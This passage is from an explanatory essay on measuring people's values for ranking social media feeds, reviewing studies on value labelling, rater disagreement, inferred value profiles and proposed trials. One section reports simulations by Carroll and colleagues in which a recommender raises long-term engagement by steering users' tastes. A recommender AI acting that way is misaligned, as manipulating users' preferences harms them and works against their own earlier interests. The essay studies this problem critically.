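Martin's four posts make six pairs. His engagement and value rankings agree on only one pair, with both placing the friend's post ahead of the explainer, so tau is (1 − 5)/6, or −0.67. Across 188 feeds from the 47 participants, tau averaged 0.06, meaning the two rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs.

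The tau of 0.06 between the value ranking and X's is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. Unrelated rankings have an average tau of zero, so sorting the posts alphabetically by author, or by value scores the model had made up at random, would probably also give a figure close to zero. The low tau shows that the value ranking differs from X's, but not which of them serves people's values better.

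Ties may explain even the small positive tau. Tied posts keep X's order, so the two finished rankings always order them the same way. If 6% of pairs were tied and the rest were in a random order, tau would be 0.06.

The comparison also includes only posts that X had already selected for the user before the researchers reordered them, and that selection might have favoured or worked against the user's values. The audit of 715 X users addresses this question more directly, because it examined whether X was more or less likely to amplify posts in line with people's values.

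A similar problem affects the finding that engagement feeds favour individualistic values. Hedonism and stimulation were the strongest values in participants' original feeds, well ahead of values concerned with other people. They were also the most common values across all 212,663 posts collected for the second experiment. X may have promoted such posts, or people may write a lot of them. Scoring a chronological feed from the same accounts would help distinguish between these explanations.

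### Different readers, different values

All these results depend on the value scores, and people often disagree about which values a post expresses. Epstein and colleagues collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans and had 1,079 other Americans rate them. After a short training, each rater scored 30 posts from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values. The final set has 5,211 posts, with a median of six raters each.

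In one post, an American football player thanked his fourth-grade teacher. Two raters saw different values in it, though neither had misread it. One thought the post was about the importance of thanking those who inspire us, and saw caring and dependability. The other thought it was about the player's success, and saw achievement.

The researchers measured agreement as the rank correlation between two people's orderings of the 19 values for the same post. The correlation is 1 when the orderings are identical.

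| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on 600 posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| The trained model, adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

The untrained model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another. Training it on posts where raters largely agreed made it a better predictor of an individual's ratings than another randomly chosen person's ratings were.

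For the last row, the researchers had to find out how each person reads values in posts. In a preliminary study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts, and a statistical analysis picked out the 25 post-value pairs that best captured their disagreements. Everyone in the main study also rated these 25 pairs. For each value, another model combined a person's 25 answers with the trained model's scores to predict how that person would rate other posts. These models adjusted the scores most for humility, caring and dependability, the values raters disagreed about most.

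For eight of the 19 values, including stimulation, dominance and security of society, how strongly raters held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. The researchers suggest that people may project their values onto what they read. If so, a platform that scored posts as Martin sees them would find some match between his values and his feed even if it chose the posts at random.

Such disagreement can change the order of a feed. Suppose Martin rates his friend's post 4 for caring, where the model gave it a 6, because he reads it partly as a complaint about the hospital. He also gives the explainer a 6 for concern and a 5 for security. With the same weights, his friend's post scores 4 and the explainer 4.25, so the explainer ranks first. A platform would have to decide whether to use Martin's reading, the average reader's reading or what his friend meant.

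### Why the same labels look good in one paper and poor in the other

The ranking paper reports much better figures for GPT-4o, although it tests the model on posts from the same collection. On average, the model's scores were 0.95 points from the mean human rating, while a single person's scores were 1.07 points from the mean of the other raters. The researchers conclude that the model agrees with the consensus more closely than an individual does. These figures are compatible with those of Epstein and colleagues because the two papers measure different things.

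Suppose one rater gives a post a 1 for caring and 0 for everything else, while another gives it a 1 for tolerance and 0 for everything else. They agree exactly on 17 values and differ by one point on the other two, an average difference of about 0.1. Yet their rank correlation is slightly below zero, because each rater's highest-scoring value got a 0 from the other. If both had given 0 for everything, they would have agreed perfectly, but a correlation can't be calculated when all the scores are the same, so Epstein and colleagues had to leave such cases out. They therefore call their measure extremely conservative and use it only to compare methods with each other.

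Average error has the opposite weakness. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are low, and a model can do well by giving low scores. In Epstein and colleagues' data, the average human rating for dominance was below 0.5, so a model that gave every post a 0 would have been off by less than 0.5 points on average, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4o. That model would be useless for ranking because it would give every post the same score.

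Comparing the model with an average also gives it an advantage. If four people rate a post 0, 2, 4 and 6 for caring, the mean is 3, and a model that answers 3 has no error. Each person's rating differs from the mean of the other three by 2.7 points on average. The model beats all four people on this test, but it matches none of their ratings and differs from them by 2 points on average.

To rank a feed by caring, the software has to put posts in the right order on caring. Neither figure measures this directly, and the rank correlation compares the order of values within one post. Epstein and colleagues provide some evidence on how well posts can be ordered. Before the human ratings, they had GPT-4o score the posts roughly so that they could include enough examples of rare values. The table gives the average human rating of posts that GPT-4o had scored high or low on each of the five values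 Martin weighted.

| Value | Posts the model scored 4 or more | Posts the model scored below 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Caring | 2.55 | 1.24 |
| Concern for all people | 2.45 | 0.85 |
| Security of society | 1.39 | 0.65 |
| Stimulation | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Dominance | 0.47 | 0.37 |

The model was useful for finding posts that people associate with caring or concern, though people saw much less of both values than the model predicted. It was almost no help in finding posts that people associate with dominance. For humility, which isn't in the table, the difference between the two groups of posts wasn't statistically significant.

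Part of the gap comes from how people gave their ratings. To save time, they first marked which broad groups of values were present, then rated specific values only within those groups, so they may have missed some. The gap could still change the order of Martin's feed. The clip lost 2 points because the model gave it a 4 for dominance. With a rating of 0.47, the human average for such posts, it would lose only about a quarter of a point. Its score would rise to −0.49, just ahead of the dog video at −0.50.

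### A library of 78 values

*Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) offered users a much longer list. The researchers started with 145 values from six sources, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs, a taxonomy of what Reddit communities care about, and the list that Stray and colleagues compiled for recommenders. They dropped values that a model couldn't identify in a single post, such as diversity of content, which is a property of a whole feed. That left 111, which they reduced to 78 by merging values that tended to appear in the same posts.

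A language model labels each value in a post as absent, weak or strong, and a browser extension reranks the user's X feed by the values they choose to see more or less of. The researchers checked the model's labels for 12 of the values against ratings from five people per post. On a scale from 0 to 2, the model's labels differed from the mean human rating by 0.45 on average, while a single rater's differed from the mean of the other raters by 0.61. This comparison favours the model for the same reason as before.

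In an experiment with 257 people, those who had the full library could describe what they wanted more precisely than those who had only the values from one of the six sources. Some of the sources include qualities such as humour, which many people want from a feed but has no place of its own on Schwartz's circle.

Merging values on a long list because they appear in the same posts can combine values that matter to different people. If most posts about tradition on X were also about religious faith, the procedure might combine the two, and Ruth, who wants to keep up old customs, could no longer ask for tradition without also asking for faith. The result also depends on the model, because a model that confuses two values will make them seem to occur together.

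*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* argues that Schwartz's scheme has an advantage over Alexandria because it specifies which values conflict. But the paper's ranking formula doesn't use this information. Users can set both tradition and independent thought to 1, and the software will add up the scores without warning them of the conflict. Schwartz's theory could help designers build an interface that gives such warnings, but so far its main practical advantage is that 19 sliders are easier to manage than 78.

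### Values in readers' own words

Both systems ask users what they want. Other researchers have tried to infer people's values from their writing, so that nobody has to fill in a questionnaire or move a slider.

*On the Same Page?* (Doting, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, used this approach to test whether ordinary book recommenders already reflect readers' values. It used the Personal Values Dictionary, which assigns each of 1,080 English words to one of Schwartz's ten original values. Doting counted these words in reviews by about 17,700 users of the book site Goodreads to build a profile of which values came up most for each reader. Doting then built a second profile from the descriptions of the books recommended to that reader.

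Four standard recommenders with no information about values produced an average tau of 0.24 between the two profiles, with individual scores ranging from 0.13 to 0.29. Doting describes this as weak but positive alignment, and suggests that recommenders partly capture people's values by learning from what people read.

This 0.24 can't be compared with the 0.06 for X. The figure for X measures agreement between rankings of posts, and unrelated rankings would average zero. Here tau compares how ten values rank in two texts about books. Some value words are probably common in almost any writing about books, so a reader's reviews might match another reader's recommendations fairly well. Only the amount by which the match with the reader's own recommendations exceeds that level would be evidence that the recommender had picked up the reader's values.

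Other results in the thesis are also reasons for caution. Doting raised one recommender's alignment from 0.27 to 0.34 by training it for longer, without any information about values. Adding readers' value profiles then raised it only to 0.35. In another recommender, adding the profiles raised alignment from 0.27 to 0.33, but a standard measure of accuracy fell by almost half, and the recommended books were nearly twice as popular on average. In a third, adding the profiles lowered alignment slightly.

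The profiles are rough. The dictionary method counts words regardless of the writer's opinion, so a reviewer who hates a novel's tyrant may seem to value power. In an early check on poetry reviews, readers' scores in one year had an average correlation of only 0.08 with their scores in another. Among readers with at least four reviews a year, the correlation was close to the 0.32 that the dictionary's creators had found in other texts. Even that is low for goals people are supposed to hold for years, though part of the instability may come from differences in the books they reviewed.

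The values also didn't form the circle that Schwartz's theory predicts. Self-transcendence ended up opposite openness to change, when it should have been opposite self-enhancement. Doting considers the dictionary usable for book reviews because the four groups of values were clearly separate, but that separation is only part of what the theory predicts.

Text can still carry some information about values. Epstein and colleagues describe a study by Van der Meer and colleagues that used a trained model to build value profiles of 19,000 Reddit users from 11.4 million comments. Users whose profiles differed more also tended to disagree more in discussions. But such methods work only for people who write a good deal. Martin mostly watches and scrolls, so a platform would have little of his writing to analyze.

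### Values inferred from clicks

*Multi-agents based User Values Mining for Recommendation* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using the text of the items a person has clicked on or watched. One language model is given summaries of these items in their original order and another is given them in random order, because the order shouldn't affect a stable value. Each generates several sets of values for the user. Two more models pick the best sets and debate their choices, and a final model decides if they can't agree.

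The debate is meant to reduce made-up answers, and it may make the results more consistent. But the models can agree and still describe the user incorrectly, since they all work from the same clicks. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone whose core value is benevolence but who opens an article about a violent crime on impulse. A system given this value in advance could ignore the click, but theirs has to infer the value from a history that includes such clicks.

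It also treats any profile that combines self-direction with tradition as inappropriate, because these values conflict in Schwartz's theory. The theory predicts that few people will give top priority to both, but it doesn't rule such people out. Someone who left home to start a business and still keeps every religious holiday would get a profile that makes her values look more consistent than they are.

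Adding the inferred values improved recommendations on a news dataset and a film dataset. Those tests measure how well a system predicts what people will choose. A profile can improve those predictions by summarising people's tastes, whether or not it describes their values. Ruth and Daniel opened the same church posts for opposite reasons, so the models would have identical histories to debate.

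## What a direct measure of values would have to show

A platform could wrongly infer from Daniel's clicks that he values tradition and still predict those clicks well. To find the mistake, someone would have to check the score against evidence from outside the feed. A thorough check would consist of five tests.

1. The measure agrees with other measures of the same value.
2. It differs from measures of mood and taste.
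3. It predicts choices in situations unlike the ones it came from.
4. It stays steady over time unless the person really changes.
5. The system that uses it can't easily move it.

No measure passes these tests permanently. *AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* (2026) follows a tradition from the 1950s that treats validity as something to keep testing, because a measure that works for one group or purpose may fail for another.

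### Agreement and difference

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed testing measures by using several methods to measure several traits. Two measures of one trait should agree more closely than measures of different traits. Suppose a platform scores its users on caring and tradition, once with a questionnaire and once from their clicks. The two caring scores correlate at 0.20, but the click-based scores for caring and tradition correlate at 0.60, even though the questionnaire finds almost no link between these values. Something other than a value probably links the click-based scores, perhaps the time people spend reading posts from relatives.

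*The Proxy Presumption* (2026), a paper on building social measures from numerical representations of text, treats difference from measures of other things as the more revealing test, because such a measure may really be tracking topic or style. A score meant to measure caring, for example, might only detect posts about illness. One check would be whether, among posts about illness, the score still separates the tender ones from the callous ones.

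A value score can differ from every other measure and still not help a platform rank posts. To test this, the platform could use a post's topic and author, along with Martin's mood and past ratings, to predict whether he will be glad to have seen it. It could then add his value scores to those inputs. If the predictions didn't improve, the scores would not help rank his feed, even if they described him well.

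Recommender researchers have started to apply such standards to simpler measures. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) examines measures of how well recommendations match a user's liking for popular items. Some people like both popular and obscure items, so a measure that recorded only the average would not distinguish them from people who like moderately popular ones. Users' histories are also often short, which makes the scores unstable. Both problems apply to measures of values. With averaging, for example, someone who wants solemn religious posts and wild travel videos might appear lukewarm about both tradition and novelty.

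For values themselves, researchers have run only parts of the tests.

| Test | Closest work on recommenders | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Slider settings compared with questionnaire scores | Values inferred from clicks compared with questionnaire scores |
| Difference | Checks on measures of taste for popular items | Value scores compared with mood, topic and past ratings |
| New situations | People recognising value-ranked feeds of new posts | Predictions of which unfamiliar posts people will be glad to have seen |
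| Steadiness | Word counts in book reviews from different years | Repeated measurement of the settings people choose for a feed |
| Resistance | Simulated users | Values measured before and after people use randomly assigned feeds |

Most of the gaps exist because the studies were short. Kolluri and colleagues, for example, gave people ten minutes to adjust and use their reranked feeds.

### Separating a value from a taste

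A platform can't tell from Ruth and Daniel's identical histories whether each of them values tradition or curiosity. It can learn this from a choice between the harvest supper and the monastery, and it could set up such choices on purpose.

Suppose nearly all the caring posts in Martin's feed come from friends, and nearly all the achievement posts come from strangers. He is glad to have seen 70% of the caring posts and 25% of the achievement posts, so he seems to value caring much more than achievement. The platform then shows him caring posts from strangers and achievement posts from friends.

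| Posts Martin was glad to have seen | From friends | From strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Caring | 70% | 30% |
| Achievement | 65% | 25% |

Most of what looked like a value was the user's liking for his friends. Caring posts do only 5 points better than achievement posts by the same kind of author, while friends' posts do 40 points better than strangers' posts that express the same value.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used this design to test nine language models. The researchers paired values, such as avoiding harm or being fair, with features that people regard as shallow, such as formal or informal language. Each model read up to 40 choices that an imaginary user had made between AI assistants. For example, the user might always prefer a formal assistant that avoids harm to an informal one that is fair. The researchers then swapped the features and asked the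 model whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that is fair.

The models followed the value in only 30% of more than 100,000 answers, and all nine did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Showing them more examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the value raised the rate to 33%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning instead lowered it to 25%, apparently because the reasoning focused on the surface features. Tradition was the value the models followed most often, at 51%.

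Before the swap, the examples fit both explanations equally well, so a model that picks formal language as the explanation isn't making a logical mistake. The 33% is more informative than the 30% because the instruction had removed the ambiguity. It would also help to know how people do on the models' task, but none of the human checks tested this. In one check, participants learned which value the user held and picked the expected assistant in 91% of trials. The models also did well when the researchers told them which values were involved, so they seem to have trouble inferring the value from choices.

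The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. For recommenders, the design is more useful than the score. A system that reads Martin's history and concludes that he values caring should have to predict what he will think of a caring post from a stranger.

### Asking people for their reasons

A platform could also ask people to explain their choices, but people rarely mention values when they do. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort the reasons users had given for preferring one chatbot answer to another in existing conversations about values or controversial subjects. Helpfulness came up in 55.7% of the explanations, factual accuracy in 29.5% and values in only 11.4%.

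People rarely cited values in their explanations, and this doesn't seem to be only because the answers expressed similar ones. Among the quarter of pairs whose values differed most, only 10.4% of explanations cited values, compared with 5.7% for the quarter that differed least and about 15% for those in between. The overall figure of 11.4% counts only mentions and probably understates how often values mattered, since someone may call an answer helpful because it respected her values.

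Yao and colleagues also collected a dataset, Re³Culture, from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. They then chose situations they considered important in their culture, ranked the values at stake and wrote a response. The researchers could check whether someone who put self-direction above conformity on the questionnaire did the same in a particular situation. The two orders matched for about 53% of such pairs of values, compared with 50% for guessing. Profiles borrowed from people with very different values did worse than participants' own.

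This is one of the few direct tests of whether value scores predict judgements in new situations, and 53% is a poor result. But the situation seems to explain much of how participants ranked the values. They gave conformity somewhat more weight than self-direction on law and rights (0.201 against 0.153), but far less on personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361). A profile that describes how one person differs from others can't predict a shift that most people make. A fairer test would check whether, among people who faced the same question, those with higher self-direction scores also ranked self-direction higher. Likewise, a platform would do better to use Martin's scores to decide how his feed should differ from his neighbour's.

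People's answers reveal even less about their values than their explanations do. One participant in Singapore and another in China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, the first out of concern for accuracy and the second out of concern for public safety and order. A language model judged 95.3% of the responses compatible with the values people had ranked. It still judged 84.5% compatible when each person's top two values were swapped, so most of the responses could have come from someone with different priorities.

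### Feeling that a system understands

Another approach is to ask people whether a system seems to act on what matters to them. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues developed a questionnaire for this, the Perceived Value Alignment Scale (*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, 2026). They collected 1,429 questions from earlier studies and narrowed them to 13 with the help of seven experts and several hundred users. Eight questions ask whether the system seems to understand the user, and five ask whether its actions fit what the user wanted.

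The scale passes several standard tests. Answers within each of its two parts are consistent (Cronbach's alpha is about 0.9). Scores rise with trust in the system, with correlations of about 0.6, and fall when people find the technology creepy. They are only weakly related to general enthusiasm for technology. People also rated a careful self-driving car higher for fit than a reckless one, and a travel assistant that planned a trip to London, England, higher than one that chose London, Ontario.

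The last comparison is a weak test of value alignment, because anyone would mind ending up in the wrong London, whatever their values. Hegemann and colleagues define alignment as covering goals and preferences as well as values, so a low score doesn't show which of the three the system got wrong. They also chose not to repeat the measurement, because they expect people's impressions to change with each interaction. That is reasonable for impressions, but values should change slowly, so the scale can't be used to measure them.

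Alignment researchers often treat values and preferences as the same thing. Hegemann and colleagues cite *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 94 papers and found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and 79% neither defined nor described values. The sample may exaggerate the problem because Smart and colleagues drew it from papers that cite four influential works, most of them on training models with human preferences. Researchers who build on those methods would naturally write about preferences.

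The exact figures from chatbots are unlikely to hold for feeds. A chatbot writes its answers, so one can be clearer or more accurate than another, and people sensibly choose on that basis. Posts in a feed differ in other ways, such as who wrote them and how funny they are. In both settings, though, a single choice reflects several qualities at once, and this is probably a bigger problem on a feed, where people rarely explain their choices. Platforms have one advantage over chatbot researchers, which is that they can show the same person hundreds of posts and vary the author, format and value independently.

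### When a feed moves what it measures

A feed can change a person's value score without changing their values. Suppose Martin opens 30% of posts, whatever values they express. If the feed shows him 80 posts about caring and 20 about achievement, he will open 24 about caring and 6 about achievement. A score based on counts would make him look four times as interested in caring as in achievement. Dividing each count by the number of posts shown about that value removes this error, but it doesn't help if the feed changes what he wants.

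Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model such a change with arrows of equal length. One arrow, *p*, represents a user's tastes, and another, *q*, represents an item. The user's liking for the item, written *p*·*q*, is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After each viewing, the user's new tastes point in the direction of

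*p* + *η*(*p*·*q*)*q*

where *η* is how impressionable the user is. Tastes turn towards an item the user likes and away from one he dislikes. For a liked item, each viewing divides the tangent of the angle by 1 + *η*.

Suppose Martin barely likes attack clips, at 0.10, and *η* is 0.1. After 25 clips, his liking is 0.74, and after 50 it is above 0.99. If he had started by slightly disliking them, at −0.10, the same 50 clips would have made him strongly dislike them. Dean and Morgenstern prove that in this model, a platform can show a user the same item repeatedly with very little loss of satisfaction in the long run, as long as he liked it slightly to begin with. High satisfaction would then be almost no evidence that the platform had understood him. A measure taken at the end would match his feed, but only because the feed had changed him.

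Even the best available match can change a user's tastes. If no post fits Martin exactly, repeatedly showing the closest one pulls his tastes all the way to it, along with those of other users whose tastes are near it. A random mix of posts can change his tastes less. If two kinds of post lie 30 degrees from his tastes, on opposite sides, showing each half the time makes their pulls cancel out on average. This works only if the available posts are varied enough and people become less impressionable over time. The platform also has to show Martin posts to learn his tastes, and doing so changes them.

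Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, study a recommender that learns about its users but is built on the false assumption that their tastes are fixed. The more it recommends what has worked before instead of trying other things, the more it can polarise them. Users may not object to this. Lankireddy and colleagues cite a study by Nguyen and colleagues of real film recommendations, in which users received a narrower range of films over time, and those who followed the recommendations had a good experience.

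Influence is a side effect in these models, but *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated a case in which a system benefits from changing its users. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so a system could raise engagement by steering others towards those tastes. The paper scored each system by users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

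| What the system aims for | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system optimized for long-term engagement achieved the most of it, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial tastes. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30%.

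A real platform would have to estimate people's tastes from their behaviour. When the researchers did this, they estimated the unpenalised system's score by initial tastes at 1.28, but the true score was −0.08. The penalised system still scored higher, but the estimate understated the harm. The researchers also designed the simulation to reward steering, and they note that nobody had measured how much steering happens on real platforms. Values may well be harder to change than tastes.

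To find out whether feeds change people's values, researchers would have to measure those values, randomly assign people to different feeds, and measure again. If the groups' scores moved apart, the feeds might have changed what people value or only how they answer, for instance by keeping certain posts fresh in their minds. The researchers could then give everyone the same feed for a month and measure a third time. If the difference disappeared, it probably came from recent memories.

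### The earlier self or the later one

If a feed changes someone's values, even a perfect measure won't settle which values the platform should follow. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows him some anyway, he will become a believer and want more. Suppose the first theory he sees is worth −100 to him and each later one is worth 100. If the system adds up his satisfaction as he feels it at each step, converting him gives a positive total from the third step. But at the start, Bob would have rejected all of them, including the ones he would later want as a believer.

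Following the earlier self may not solve the problem. If Bob was already a believer when the platform first measured his values, the platform would have to keep him one, and win him back if he began to have doubts. Asking him again every year might not help, since he would probably ask to stay as he was. People can also want something they will later hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He becomes one with an assistant's encouragement and hates it.

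Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find problems with all of them.

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The self at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| The final self | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The initial self | Can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
| The self who would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
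| The self at each moment, with no influence allowed | May rule out almost any action |
| The self at the next moment only | Can still reward clickbait |
| One self chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose |
| Every possible self, each of whom must find the system no worse than its absence | Often permits only doing nothing |

They also point out that people can judge two changes very differently even when both have the same mathematical structure. Suppose Martin is bored at first by posts from people who look after sick relatives, but comes to care about them and wants to read more. The numbers could be the same as Bob's, but many people would call this change an education.

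A looser version of the last rule seems most sensible for a feed. Martin today and Martin a year from now should both prefer the feed he gets to the one he would otherwise have had. If they disagree, the platform could show him how his feed and his answers have changed, and ask which direction he wants the feed to take. This would rule out some changes he would later have been grateful for, but he never asked the platform to improve him.

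### Burden, privacy and pressure

Fifty-seven questions is a lot to ask of people who opened an app to relax. Even among the 194 paid participants in the first experiment in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, 36 gave incomplete responses and another 17 failed the attention checks. But a few thousand volunteers would be enough for a platform to find out whether a measure works, and afterwards only people who wanted a value-ranked feed would have to fill in the questionnaire.

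Privacy is a more serious concern. People's values are related to how they vote and how religious they are, so a political campaign could make good use of a leaked profile. Platforms already guess at such things from behaviour, but a profile would give them better data, so it would be better not to give it to them. If posts are ranked by a weighted sum, the platform can score each post on all 19 values without knowing who will read it. Martin's weights could stay on his phone, which would do the final sorting. The platform could still learn something about his values from the posts he opened.

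A government could misuse the same weights by ordering platforms to set "following rules" to 1 and independent thought to −1 for every user. People would find this harder to notice than deleted posts. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* acknowledges that platforms or governments could use such a method to force values on people. In the method's defence, engagement ranking may already favour some values without anyone having chosen them, whereas users and auditors can inspect explicit weights. This defence works only where users set their own weights and outsiders can check that the feed follows them.

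Companies might also advertise a feed as aligned with people's values without testing it. Smart and colleagues write that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's language models to provide access to its archives because of the company's claim of value alignment, which nobody had independently evaluated. Publishing the results of the five tests would give buyers and users evidence they could check.

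### A trial with a stranger's values

Researchers could test whether measuring values is worth these drawbacks by ranking the same candidate posts in five ways and randomly assigning each person to one ranking for six months.

| Group | What determines the order |
|---|---|
| Engagement | Predicted likes, replies and watch time |
| Item ratings | Predicted answers to "Do you want to see posts like this?" |
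| Ideals | Predicted ratings of how much the person would ideally want to see each post |
| Own values | The person's value scores and the values each post expresses |
| A stranger's values | The same calculation with another participant's value scores |

The group with a stranger's values is essential. A feed ranked by Martin's values would probably contain fewer attack clips, and he might prefer it for that reason alone, as many other people would. If he did just as well with a feed ranked by a stranger's values, the benefit would come from the kind of posts that value rankings generally favour, and measuring his own values would have added nothing.

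The researchers would have to choose the strangers carefully. Most people put caring near the top and dominance near the bottom, so two profiles picked at random would often produce similar feeds, and equal results might only reflect that similarity. To avoid this, they could match people with very different profiles and rank posts by how far each profile departs from the average.

Before the trial, everyone would fill in the values questionnaire twice, a few weeks apart, and rate a set of posts. They would also write down what they hoped to get from the platform and which changes in themselves they would regret. All five groups would do this, so that no group had thought about its values more than the others. Participants wouldn't know which ranking they had been assigned.

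After three and six months, participants would report whether their time had been well spent and whether they had got what they hoped for. The researchers could then offer each person a choice between keeping the feed and taking a small payment, since people may praise a feed they wouldn't give up anything to keep. Everyone would fill in the values questionnaire again, and once more after a month on an ordinary feed.

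The trial would have to be large. If people's own values outperformed a stranger's by 0.1 standard deviations, the researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group, or 7,850 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, about 40% of participants answered the final survey. At that rate, they would have to recruit nearly 20,000 people. They would also need a platform's cooperation to change what people see on their phones.

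If people were better off with feeds ranked by their own values than with feeds ranked by a stranger's, the measure would have captured something about them that matters for a feed. To justify the questionnaire, the measure would also have to outperform item ratings, which are easier to collect. The results would be hardest to interpret if people with value-ranked feeds were the most satisfied after six months but their values had also changed the most. The researchers would then have to compare that satisfaction with what those people wrote at the start about the changes they would regret.
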